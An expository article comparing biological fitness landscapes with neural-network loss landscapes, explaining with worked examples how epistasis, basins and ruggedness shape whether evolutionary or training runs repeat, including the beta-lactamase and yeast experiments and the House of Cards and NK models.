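# How the structure of fitness landscapes and loss landscapes makes outcomes repeatable

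## What a landscape is and what it means for an outcome to repeat

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to each possible genotype of an organism. A loss landscape assigns each possible setting of a neural network's weights its error on the training data. An adapting population and a network in training both move through a very large space in small steps, towards higher fitness or lower loss. An experimenter can start either process again and compare the results, and separate runs sometimes end in the same place. Chance affects every run, but the shape of the landscape limits how much it can change the outcome.

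### Fitness landscapes

A genotype is the hereditary information an organism carries. In a landscape, it is represented as a string of letters, which stand for the four bases of DNA or the twenty amino acids of proteins. In the simplest case, a mutation swaps one letter for another. Fitness is the rate at which carriers of a genotype multiply in a given environment. Experimenters often measure a stand-in for fitness, such as the dose of antibiotic that a bacterium survives.

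Genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours. If a genotype is a string of *L* letters and each letter has *a* possible values, it has *L*(*a* − 1) neighbours in a space of *a*ᴸ genotypes. A stretch of DNA 100 bases long has 300 neighbours in a space of about 10⁶⁰ sequences, but at most 100 mutations separate any two sequences. A peak is a genotype with higher fitness than all its neighbours. The highest peak is the global peak, and any other is a local peak. A population on a local peak cannot improve by any single mutation.

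The standard model of movement on such a landscape is the adaptive walk, a sequence of single mutations, each of which raises fitness and spreads through the population before the next appears. The model holds when μN ≪ 1 ≪ sN, where N is the population size, μ the mutation rate and s the relative gain in fitness from a typical beneficial mutation. The first inequality means that mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time, and the second means that selection is strong compared with the random loss of variants. *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution* (Das and Krug, 2022) uses this regime but calls it somewhat artificial because it requires very low mutation rates. In many real populations, several mutants compete at once.

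Every step of an adaptive walk increases fitness, but there may be several fitter neighbours to move to. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) distinguish a random adaptive walk, which is equally likely to move to any fitter neighbour, from a greedy walk, which always moves to the fittest one. Das and Krug use an intermediate rule, in which the chance that a mutation spreads first is proportional to its selection coefficient, s.

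A landscape of four genotypes shows why the rule for choosing each step matters. Suppose two sites can each be 0 or 1, and the fitness values are 1.00 for 00, 1.01 for 01, 1.02 for 10 and 0.99 for 11. Both 01 and 10 are peaks, since their neighbours, 00 and 11, are less fit. From 00, a random adaptive walk chooses between the fitter neighbours with equal probability, so it reaches each peak half the time. A greedy walk chooses the fittest neighbour, so it always reaches 10. If the probability of each step is proportional to its fitness gain, the gains of 0.01 and 0.02 give a one-third chance of reaching 01 and a two-thirds chance of reaching 10.

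The word basin has two meanings, which differ in this example. The adaptive basin of a peak is the set of all genotypes from which some path of fitness-raising steps leads to it. Here 00 and 11 belong to the adaptive basins of both peaks, so the basins overlap, and a population that starts in the overlap can end at either peak. The gradient basin of a peak is the set of genotypes from which a greedy walk leads to it. Gradient basins cannot overlap, because a greedy walk can take only one path from each starting point. In the example, 00 and 11 both fall in the gradient basin of 10, and the gradient basin of 01 contains only 01 itself. The term "gradient basin" is unrelated to the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

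### Loss landscapes and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For n training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, it is the average

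L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where w stands for all the weights together, f for the network and ℓ for a penalty on each error. A network with a million weights has a loss landscape over a million dimensions. Lower is better, so minima take the place of peaks. A minimum is a setting from which no small change of the weights lowers the loss.

Gradient descent is the usual method for lowering the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The algorithm repeatedly moves every weight a little against its slope, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent, and they draw the starting weights at random. A number called the seed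 fixes these random choices. Training again with a new seed is the nearest counterpart to founding a new population.

A network with a single weight w shows how two training runs can reach the same outcome with different weights. Its output is w² times its input, and its only training example is the input 1 with the desired output 1. The squared-error loss is (w² − 1)², which has minima at w = 1 and w = −1, and its slope is 4w(w² − 1). Starting from w = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 0.65, then to 0.80, and then closer and closer to 1. Starting from −0.5, it takes the same steps with the signs reversed and approaches −1. Both runs end with the same loss and the same function, since either weight multiplies every input by 1.

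Exact gradient descent is like a greedy walk in that each starting point leads to at most one destination. With random batches, two runs from identical starting weights can finish in different minima. Machine-learning researchers also speak of a training basin, a region of weight space in which straight lines of low loss connect trained networks. A training basin groups the end points of runs rather than their possible starting points, which is what an adaptive basin groups.

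### Origins of the question

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, depicting it as rugged terrain with peaks and valleys. He worried that a population would become trapped on a low peak. His proposed remedy, according to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, was a large population divided into partly isolated groups. Genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies, has more effect in small groups, so they can diverge. A group that happens on a better combination of genes then spreads. Wright wanted to explain how populations reach high fitness, and his remedy depended on the groups evolving differently.

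The British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith shifted attention from the landscape's peaks to the paths across it. In *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), he compared evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate must be a word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970), he argued that for natural selection to work, functional proteins must form a connected network that single mutations can cross without passing through a useless intermediate. Evolution may therefore fail to reach an excellent sequence if every path to it includes a useless one.

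About twenty years later, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould put the question in its best-known form in his book *Wonderful Life*. He asked whether anything like the present living world would appear if one could rewind the tape of life and play it again. Lobkovsky and Koonin (2012), in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, summarise his answer as that the result would differ dramatically, because histories that start almost identically soon diverge. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, notes that "no" was long the classical answer but that accumulating data now challenge it, including many cases in which distinct taxa evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes.

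Nobody can rerun the history of life, so Lobkovsky and Koonin asked a narrower question about how similar the evolutionary routes are between a known starting phenotype and a known final one. They concluded that a real replay of evolution might resemble the existing diversity of life considerably more than Gould expected. That is a large extrapolation from their evidence, which came from short-term adaptation in fixed environments. The complete experimental landscapes of the time combined at most eight mutations.

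### Repeatability as a number

Repeatability is the probability that two independent runs give the same outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the probability that both runs give the first outcome is p₁², the probability that both give the second is p₂², and repeatability is the sum of all these squares. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy 2009) introduced the term in this sense for mutational paths.

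If runs on a landscape end at three genotypes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the repeatability is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A process with n equally likely outcomes has a repeatability of 1/n, so the inverse of the repeatability, here about 2.2, is the effective number of outcomes. Das and Krug extend the measure to k runs by raising each probability to the power k instead of squaring it. In this example, three runs would all end at the same genotype with probability 0.216 + 0.027 + 0.001, or about 0.24.

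The effective number of outcomes can be far smaller than the number of possible ones. Das and Krug calculated the probability that the same mutation is the first to spread in two populations, when each has the same n beneficial mutations available. If all the mutations are equally good, the probability is 1/n. If their benefits follow an exponential distribution, the average probability is 2/(n + 1), roughly double. If the distribution has a tail heavy enough that a few mutations are far better than the rest, the average stops depending on n once n is large. For a tail in which the density of benefits s falls off as 1/s^(1+α), with α between 0 and 1, the average approaches 1 − α as n grows. In this heavy-tailed case, however, the probability varies widely between systems with the same distribution, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

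For 48 mutations that help the bacterium *Escherichia coli* resist the antibiotic cefotaxime, the effective number at the lowest of four doses was close to what an exponential distribution predicts, about half the actual number. It fell as the dose rose, because stronger selection widened the differences in fitness between the mutations, so fewer of them mattered to the outcome.

With a limited number of runs, the safest estimate of the chance that two runs end at the same genotype is the fraction of pairs that match. Suppose ten runs end six times at one genotype, three times at another and once at a third. Of the 45 pairs, 15 + 3 = 18 match, so the estimate is 0.40. Summing the squares of the observed fractions would give 0.46, which is too high because it also counts each run as matching itself.

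Some researchers prefer entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures uncertainty about the outcome and rises as repeatability falls. *Scaling properties of evolutionary paths in a biophysical model of protein adaptation* (2014) applies entropy to evolutionary paths, and it is zero if only one path is accessible. For outcomes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, entropy is about 0.90 using natural logarithms, equivalent to 2.5 equally likely outcomes. The sum of squares gives 2.2 because it gives less weight to rare outcomes. An advantage of the sum of squares is that it is the probability that two runs have the same outcome, which one can check directly by running the process in pairs.

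Neither measure is the same as predictability in the statistical sense. *Quantitative systems-based prediction of antimicrobial resistance evolution* illustrates the difference with a deck of cards. The odds of drawing each card are known exactly, but two draws from full decks give the same card only once in 52 times on average.

Repeatability also depends on both the landscape and the process that moves across it. On the four-genotype landscape above, walks from 00 have a repeatability of 0.50 under the random rule, 0.56 under the proportional rule and 1 under the greedy rule. Using real data on an antibiotic-resistance enzyme, Roy obtained different values for the same set of accessible paths: 7.8% when all beneficial mutations were equally likely to spread and 20.9% when those with larger gains were more likely to spread. Population size matters too. *Evolutionary advantage of small populations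 on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) describes a model with three possible first steps, in which the repeatability of the first step rises from 1/3 to 1 as the population grows.

When an experiment ends can also affect which evolutionary route appears more likely. Bauer and Gokhale (2015), in *Repeatability of evolution on epistatic landscapes*, modelled two routes to the same double mutant. One passed through an unfit intermediate that mutated onward very quickly. This route supplied most of the early arrivals but was less likely overall, so an experiment that ended early would have wrongly identified it as the more likely route.

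### Levels of description

Two runs can agree in one respect and differ in another, so a repeatability figure means little unless we know which features of the runs were compared.

| Level | In evolution | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The order in which mutations spread | The sequence of weight settings |
| Genotype or weights | The final sequence | The final weights |
| Mechanism | The genes and biochemical changes behind a trait | The internal computation behind an output |
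| Phenotype or function | The trait itself | The output for each input |
| Fitness or loss | The final fitness | The final loss |

The example with three endpoints shows how repeatability depends on the level of description. Suppose that the genotypes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 produce the same phenotype. There are then two phenotypic outcomes, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and repeatability rises from 0.46 to 0.52. If the genotypes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 share a phenotype instead, it rises to 0.82. Merging two outcomes with probabilities p and q adds 2pq to repeatability, because (p + q)² = p² + q² + 2pq. A coarser description therefore never lowers repeatability, and it raises it most when it merges two common outcomes. At the level of fitness, repeatability may reach 1 simply because every run succeeded.

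When a trait depends on many sites, its phenotype can be much more predictable than its genotype. *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013), a theoretical paper, measures predictability by how much of the variation found across all replicate populations is already present in a single one. By this measure, selection for a particular trait value can make phenotypes highly predictable but not genotypes, because a great many genotypes give nearly the same value. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013), also theoretical, argues that this combination of high phenotypic and low genotypic predictability is general among complex quantitative traits.

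Outcomes that agree at a coarse level may also agree only under the conditions tested. Lobkovsky and Koonin describe an experiment on *E. coli* adapting to glucose in which the mutants all did equally well on glucose but differed greatly on other nutrients. Similarly, two networks with equal training loss can give different outputs for inputs that were not in the training data.

### A good outcome, the same outcome, the same route

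How good the outcomes of a set of runs are depends on the height of their endpoints, while how repeatable they are depends on how the endpoints are spread, whatever their height. Runs can therefore scatter over many excellent peaks or all end on the same poor one. Biologists discuss whether populations reach good outcomes in terms of navigability, the ease with which a population can reach high fitness. Srivastava and colleagues point out that navigability has no agreed quantitative definition.

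Evolving populations can reach the same endpoint by different paths. On an additive landscape, where each mutation has the same effect whatever other mutations are present, there is a single peak and every adaptive walk ends there, so the repeatability of the endpoint is 1. But a population that lacks five beneficial mutations can acquire them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. If all the orders are equally likely, the repeatability of the path is 1/120, or less than 1%. Two runs that follow the same complete path, however, must end at the same genotype.

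Requiring two paths to match exactly is a strict test, because paths that differ only in the order of two mutations count as completely different. Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin (2011), in *Predictability of evolutionary trajectories in fitness landscapes*, therefore introduced a graded measure, the mean path divergence. For two paths with the same start and end, they count the mutations between each genotype on one path and the nearest genotype on the other, then average these counts. They then average over all pairs of paths, weighting each pair by the probability that two runs would follow it. A landscape with few accessible paths can therefore have a higher divergence than one with many, if its paths lie farther apart. The divergence was greater on smooth landscapes than on rough ones among those they examined, which came from a protein-folding model, artificial additive landscapes with added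 noise, and two enzymes.

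## Epistasis: how interactions between mutations limit the routes

On an additive landscape, beneficial mutations can spread in any order, but real mutations often interact. A mutation that improves one version of an enzyme may do nothing for another, or damage it. Biologists call this epistasis, meaning that a mutation's effect depends on the mutations already present. Epistasis can close some routes to a peak and create extra peaks, so it may make the route more repeatable but the endpoint less so.

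### Three kinds of epistasis

The simplest case has two mutations and four genotypes: 00 has neither mutation, 10 has only the first, 01 has only the second, and 11 has both. Ferretti, Weinreich and colleagues (2015), in *Epistasis and constraints in fitness landscapes*, express epistasis as

e = f(11) + f(00) − f(10) − f(01),

where f is the logarithm of fitness. The logarithm is needed because independent mutations multiply fitness. If one mutation raises it by 10% and the other by 20%, the two together should raise it by 32%, since 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so e is zero when the mutations do not interact.

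| Kind of epistasis | f(00) | f(10) | f(01) | f(11) | e | Open routes from 00 to 11 | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Both | 11 |
| Magnitude, diminishing returns | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | −1 | Both | 11 |
| Magnitude, increasing returns | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4 | Both | 11 |
| Sign | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Only through 01 | 11 |
| Reciprocal sign | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Neither | 00 and 11 |

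Magnitude epistasis changes the size of a mutation's effect but not its direction, so both routes stay open. In the row for sign epistasis, the mutation at the first position lowers f from 2 to 1 if it occurs first, but raises f from 4 to 5 if it occurs second. This blocks the route through 10. In the row for reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation is harmful alone but beneficial once the other is present, which blocks both routes and makes 00 a second peak.

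The kind of epistasis depends on whether each mutation's effect changes direction when the other mutation is present, not on the size of e. In the table, e is larger for increasing returns, which block neither route, than for reciprocal sign epistasis, which blocks both. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* multiplies each mutation's effect without the other mutation by its effect with it. If both products are positive, the epistasis is of magnitude only, and if both are negative, it is reciprocal sign epistasis. Taking the logarithm of fitness can create or remove magnitude epistasis, but it cannot change the direction of any effect.

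For larger landscapes, Ferretti and colleagues use a measure called γ, the correlation between a mutation's effect in one genotype and its effect in a neighbouring genotype, averaged over all pairs of mutations. It equals 1 when there is no epistasis. In the table, it is 0.64 for the sign row and −0.80 for the reciprocal row.

### Fewer routes, and sometimes more endpoints

The rows of the table differ in repeatability. Suppose a population starts at 00 and is equally likely to take any beneficial mutation. Without epistasis, every run ends at 11, but two runs take the same route only half the time. With sign epistasis, every run ends at 11 by the same route. With reciprocal sign epistasis, a population at 00 cannot move, and one that starts at 10 or 01 is equally likely to climb to either peak, so two such runs end at the same peak only half the time.

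The same contrast holds for more mutations. A direct path to a peak d mutations away makes each of the d changes once. Srivastava and colleagues note that without sign epistasis, all d! direct paths are accessible and no other paths are. Magnitude epistasis can make some of these direct paths more likely than others, but only sign epistasis can make any of them inaccessible.

Closing off paths matters most for repeatability when it leaves a population only one step to higher fitness. Ferretti and colleagues count chains of genotypes that each have exactly one fitter neighbour, so that every next step is forced. Some of their chain measures are highest at an intermediate level of epistasis.

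### The beta-lactamase experiment

Beta-lactamase is a bacterial enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006) examines five mutations in the enzyme's gene that together make *E. coli* highly resistant to cefotaxime, one of these antibiotics. Four of them each change one amino acid in the enzyme. G238S, for example, replaces the glycine at position 238 with serine. The fifth, g4205a, lies outside the coding part of the gene and increases the gene's expression about 2.5-fold.

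The team built all 2⁵ = 32 combinations and measured the lowest concentration of cefotaxime that stopped bacteria carrying each one from growing. Resistance rose from 0.088 micrograms per millilitre with no mutations to 4,100 with all five, a factor of about 47,000, which is less than the 100,000 that the paper quotes from earlier work. Each of the other 31 variants had at least one mutation that increased its resistance, so the landscape had a single peak.

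Each mutation can occur in 16 backgrounds, which are the combinations of the other four. Only G238S helped in all of them.

| Mutation | Backgrounds where it raises resistance | Where it lowers resistance | Where it has no clear effect | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G238S | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| E104K | 15 | 1 | 0 | 9.7 |
| A42G | 12 | 0 | 4 | 5.9 |
| M182T | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2.8 |
| g4205a | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1.4 |

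The other four mutations increase resistance only in some genetic backgrounds, so resistance rises at every step on just 18 of the 120 direct paths. The remaining 102 paths each contain at least one step that selection for resistance would not favour.

The biochemistry explains part of this pattern. G238S speeds up the breakdown of cefotaxime but makes the enzyme less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable, although it slightly slows the breakdown. Alone, M182T gave a resistance of 0.063, not clearly different from the starting 0.088. When added after G238S, it raised resistance from 1.4 to 32. If the two effects had multiplied, the double mutant would have reached only about 1.

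The 18 accessible paths differ widely in probability. Weinreich and colleagues first assumed that every beneficial mutation has the same chance of spreading next. From the starting enzyme, only G238S and E104K raise resistance, so G238S comes first half the time. Three mutations are then beneficial, and E104K comes next a third of the time. After that, only one mutation is beneficial at each step, first A42G, then M182T, then g4205a. The probability of this path is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/6, twenty times the probability if all 120 orders were equally likely. Swapping the order of E104K and A42G cuts the probability to 1/18, because three mutations are still beneficial after G238S and A42G.

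Under this equal-chance rule, four paths account for half of the runs and ten for about 90%. Under the more realistic rule that mutations with larger effects are more likely to spread, two paths account for half and ten for about 99%. Roy calculated a path repeatability of 7.8% under the first rule, equivalent to about 13 equally likely paths, and 20.9% under the second, equivalent to about 5.

These figures depend on excluding neutral steps, which leave resistance unchanged. Roy found that allowing them opens 78 of the 120 paths. Under the equal-chance rule, repeatability falls only from 7.8% to 7.4% if a neutral mutation is 1% as likely to spread as a beneficial one, but it falls to 1.9% if the two are equally likely to spread. Allowing two mutations to occur at once raises the number of paths to 147, and repeatability is 6.6% if double steps are 1% as likely as single ones. The number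 of open paths can therefore change greatly with little effect on repeatability, because most of the new paths are improbable.

### How far the result extends

The experiment by Weinreich and colleagues supports a claim about the order in which five known mutations accumulate, which is narrower than their conclusion that replaying protein evolution might be "surprisingly repetitive". They chose the mutations for their large joint effect, assumed that selection acted only on cefotaxime resistance, and left out gene transfer between bacteria. Other mutations in the gene could add routes or lead to different outcomes.

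Work on other variants of the same enzyme shows that the available routes depend on the mutations and the drug. *Designing Antibiotic Cycling Strategies by Determining and Understanding Local Adaptive Landscapes* examined the routes to two resistant variants, TEM-50 and TEM-85, under 15 antibiotic treatments. No treatment gave a path to TEM-50 along which resistance rose at every step. Two treatments gave such paths to TEM-85. Cefotaxime gave two paths on a landscape with two peaks, and ceftazidime gave three paths on a landscape with four peaks.

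*Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examined subsets of a four-site protein landscape and also found that a few accessible paths captured most of the probability in each one. However, it analysed only subsets where the quadruple mutant was the sole peak, so it provides little evidence about landscapes where runs can end in different places.

Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*, found both situations within one organism, the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. They looked at sets of four mutations, each with 4! = 24 direct paths to the fittest genotype. One set had a single peak and 9 accessible paths, another had three peaks and no accessible paths, and a third had four peaks and 2 accessible paths.

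They also argued that small landscapes overstate how repeatable routes are. If fitness values are completely random, fitness rises at every step of a given path of L mutations with probability 1/L!. There are L! such paths, so on average one is accessible, however large L is. If related genotypes have even slightly similar fitness, the average number of accessible paths grows with L, although each path becomes less likely to be accessible. In the fungus data, too, genotypes that are further apart have more accessible paths between them on average. Sign epistasis may therefore close nearly all the routes across a large landscape but still leave too many open for runs to repeat one another closely.

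### What epistasis implies about peaks

A landscape cannot have several peaks without reciprocal sign epistasis. Poelwijk and colleagues proved this in 2011, and Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) outline the argument in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign*. Many chains of single mutations connect any two peaks, including chains that go downhill. The proof uses the chain whose lowest point is as high as possible. The genotypes on either side of that lowest point are both fitter than it is, and a fourth genotype, one mutation away from each of them, completes a square. If the fourth genotype were fitter than the lowest point, the chain could pass through it instead and stay higher, which contradicts the choice of chain. So the lowest point and the fourth genotype, at opposite corners of the square, are both less fit than the other two, which is reciprocal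 sign epistasis.

Saona and colleagues extended the result to any number of peaks, showing that a landscape with n peaks has at least n − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis. Their proof uses a network that links each genotype to its fittest neighbour, if that neighbour is fitter. This produces n separate clusters, one around each peak. Each instance of reciprocal sign epistasis adds a link between its two fitter corners. They prove that these added links join all the clusters, which takes at least n − 1 links. Their example with three mutations has three peaks and three such instances, one more than the minimum.

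The theorem assumes that neighbouring genotypes never have exactly equal fitness. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Ivankov and Zorin showed in 2026 that a landscape with neutral mutations can have several peaks without sign epistasis between any pair of single mutations. Such a landscape must still have a modified form of reciprocal sign epistasis between groups of mutations.

Reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee a second peak, because a third mutation may open an uphill route around the blocked ones. Suppose f is 2 for 000, 1 for both 100 and 010, and 6 for 110. Both two-step routes from 000 to 110 are blocked because their first step lowers fitness. Suppose also that f is 3 for 001, 4 for both 101 and 011, and 5 for 111. The only peak is then 110, and a population can climb to it from 000 through 001, 101 and 111, gaining the third mutation first and losing it last.

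Srivastava and colleagues note that a landscape with many sites can have a single peak even though almost any pair of sites shows reciprocal sign epistasis in any background. Crona and colleagues found that a landscape must have at least two peaks if it has reciprocal sign epistasis and no other kind of sign epistasis. Beyond such special cases, local interactions are a weak guide to the number of peaks. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) shows that landscapes with similar amounts of reciprocal sign epistasis can differ substantially in their number of peaks, for example because some sites matter much more than others. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) left open whether any local test could determine if a landscape has several peaks.

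A single peak also doesn't guarantee that a population will reach it in a reasonable time. In 2019 work reviewed by Srivastava and colleagues, Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes with sign epistasis but no reciprocal sign epistasis, where the route to the only peak is extremely long. On one with 120 sites, a population that fixed one mutation per second would take longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Nobody knows whether such landscapes occur in nature.

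### Predictable fitness from unpredictable mutations

The interactions within beta-lactamase depend on which mutations occur together. In global epistasis, a mutation's effect instead depends mainly on an overall property of the genetic background, usually its fitness. The most common pattern is diminishing returns, in which a beneficial mutation helps less in a fitter background.

In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) tested how a population's genotype affects its later evolution, using the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. They started 432 lines from one clone and let them evolve for 240 generations. They then picked one clone from each of 64 lines, chosen to cover a range of fitness. These 64 clones differed from the original by about four mutations on average. Each founded ten new populations,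 and all 640 populations evolved for another 500 generations.

Fitter founders gained fitness more slowly. The team sequenced 104 evolved clones and found that the founder's genotype did not constrain which mutations came next. *Meeting Report on Experimental Approaches to Evolution and Ecology Using Yeast* describes a talk in which Kryazhimskiy said that all the founders acquired mutations at random from a common pool. When the team rebuilt combinations of these mutations, the beneficial mutations had consistently smaller effects in fitter backgrounds, even though they affected various biological processes.

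This makes fitness predictable because it shrinks the differences between populations. Suppose each beneficial mutation closes a fifth of the remaining gap between a population's fitness and some ceiling. After five mutations, a population that began 10 points below the ceiling is 3.3 points below it, and one that began 2 points below is 0.7 points below. The difference has shrunk from 8 points to 2.6, whichever mutations each population acquired. Fitness can therefore be repeatable even when the DNA changes behind it are random. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports that the genes and pathways that mutate are often moderately predictable, even where the exact DNA changes are not.

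Later, larger yeast experiments support the pattern. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* (Persson, Stenberg and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 18,000 populations, each lacking one gene, and found that initial fitness and diminishing returns predicted their adaptation almost perfectly. *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis* (Ardell, Martsul and colleagues, 2024) measured about 100 mutations in 42 strains and six environments. The relation between a mutation's effect and the strain's fitness was nearly the same in every environment. The environment mainly changed the fitness level at which most mutations switch between helping and harming.

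Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, showed that diminishing returns can arise from many small interactions, without a special mechanism. A very fit genotype usually has many interactions that happen to be favourable, so a change at any one site is more likely to disrupt some of them.

The effect of global epistasis on routes and endpoints depends on its form. If fitness always rises with an underlying additive trait, a mutation that is beneficial in one genotype is beneficial in all of them, so beneficial mutations can accumulate in any order. If the trait has an intermediate optimum, two mutations that each reach it alone will overshoot it together, and each single mutant is then a peak. Srivastava and colleagues also describe a strong version of diminishing returns, in which any set of mutations helps a genotype less than it would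 help one carrying only some of that genotype's mutations. Under this condition, a population with none of the mutations can reach every peak by every direct path. High fitness is then easy to reach, but if there are several peaks, it is hard to predict which one a population will reach.

### Epistasis that changes with the background

Two mutations may show a given type of epistasis, such as sign epistasis, in only one genetic background. In the data of Weinreich and colleagues, when G238S is already present, M182T raises resistance from 1.4 to 32, while g4205a alone has no effect. When both G238S and E104K are present, resistance is 360, and neither M182T nor g4205a changes it alone, but together they raise it to 2,100.

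In 2025, researchers reported that the epistasis between two mutations often changes with the genetic background, and they called it "fluid". They used a landscape of about 260,000 variants of nine DNA bases in *folA*, the *E. coli* gene for the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase. For each pair of mutations, they classified the epistasis in every combination of the other seven bases. One typical pair showed some form of sign epistasis in about 8% of high-fitness backgrounds and 27% of low-fitness ones. In most of the remaining backgrounds, the pair showed magnitude epistasis or none.

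Adding a third mutation changed the kind of epistasis between two others more than half the time. Even a mutation that leaves the protein's amino acids unchanged did so in about 45% of cases in high-fitness backgrounds and 75% in low-fitness ones. The low-fitness figure is less reliable because small differences between barely functional variants are easily confused with measurement error. But if interactions keep changing, a survey of mutation pairs in one genotype cannot show which routes will be open after a few more mutations.

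Global epistasis was also much weaker within this gene than across the yeast genome. Only 16 of the 108 possible mutations had effects that depended strongly on the background's fitness, and 14 of them were at the two positions most important for the enzyme's function. For 77 mutations, background fitness explained less than a fifth of the variation in their effects. But genotypes of similar fitness had similar proportions of helpful, harmful and neutral mutations available, especially at high fitness, even though the particular mutations differed.

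## Ruggedness and overlapping basins

Biologists usually measure ruggedness by counting peaks, but the number of peaks is a poor guide to how repeatable endpoints are or how hard good ones are to reach. Both also depend on the heights of the peaks and how much their adaptive basins overlap.

### Three model landscapes

The House of Cards model gives every genotype a random fitness, independent of all the others. One mutation can therefore take a genotype from the top of the range to the bottom. With L sites and a possible letters at each, a genotype and its (a − 1)L neighbours have (a − 1)L + 1 fitness values between them, all from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The probability that a random genotype is a peak is therefore

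1/((a − 1)L + 1),

whatever the shape of the distribution. For nine DNA positions, this is 1/(3 × 9 + 1) = 1/28, which gives an average of about 9,360 peaks among the 4⁹ = 262,144 genotypes. The number varies less between landscapes than it would if peaks were scattered independently. As Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, point out, two neighbours cannot both be peaks, which keeps the peaks apart.

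Most of these peaks are local, but few have low fitness. If fitness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a formula in the review by Srivastava and colleagues gives an average peak fitness of 28/29, or about 0.97.

Random landscapes are also easier to cross than one might expect from their many peaks. Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, consider two genotypes whose fitness ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by β. A given path of ℓ steps between them is accessible with probability β^(ℓ−1)/(ℓ − 1)!, because the ℓ − 1 intermediates must all lie between the two ends in fitness and come in increasing order. This probability is tiny for a long path, but there are enormously many paths, including indirect ones. For long sequences, there is almost never an accessible path if β is below a sharp threshold. Above the threshold, the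 probability that a path exists stays above zero however long the sequences are, and simulations suggest that it approaches 1. For sequences that differ at every site, the threshold is about 0.88 with two letters per site and 0.51 with four.

Two random DNA sequences differ at only about three-quarters of their sites, so the formula gives a threshold of about 0.47. Since peaks on a long sequence rank close to 1, most of them should be accessible from nearly every genotype in the lowest 53% of the ranking. This agrees with a 2026 calculation, cited by Srivastava and colleagues, that the average basin contains 52.8% of all genotypes. The basins of different peaks consist largely of the same low-fitness genotypes, so a population that starts at one of these genotypes has accessible paths to a great many peaks.

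In the NK model, the number of interactions between sites controls how rugged the landscape is. N is the number of sites, written L here. Each site's contribution to fitness is drawn at random for each combination of letters at that site and K other sites. The landscape is additive when K = 0. When K = L − 1, each contribution depends on the whole genotype, and the model becomes a House of Cards.

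At intermediate values of K, an NK landscape has fewer peaks than a House of Cards, but its highest peak can be much harder to reach. Krug and Oros explain why with a version in which the sites are divided into separate blocks, each a small House of Cards. Suppose there are 100 sites, each with two possible letters, in 50 blocks of two. A genotype is a peak only if every block is at its own peak. Each block has 4/3 peaks on average, so the landscape has an average of (4/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million peaks, compared with about 10²⁸ for a House of Cards with 100 sites.

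Suppose a population starts at the genotype that differs from the highest peak at every site. In each block, a square of four genotypes, the population must climb from one corner to the opposite one, which is the fittest. It cannot if the starting corner is fitter than both corners in between, which happens a third of the time. The probability that it can climb all 50 blocks is (2/3)⁵⁰, less than two in a billion. On a long House of Cards sequence with two letters per site, the corresponding probability is about 12%.

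The difference arises because the House of Cards model allows detours. In that model, a mutation at any other site gives all four corners of the square new fitness values, which may open a way round. In the block model, mutations elsewhere don't change the square, so reciprocal sign epistasis within a block is a permanent barrier. Krug and Oros report that the most common versions of the NK model have the same weakness if K stays fixed as the sequence grows.

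Independent blocks also make endpoints less repeatable. A two-site block has two peaks with probability 1/3. When it does, half of all random starts lie below both peaks, and two random adaptive walks that begin at the same one of these starts reach different peaks half the time. The two walks therefore reach different peaks in a given block with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. They reach the same peak in all 50 blocks with probability (11/12)⁵⁰, or about 1.3%.

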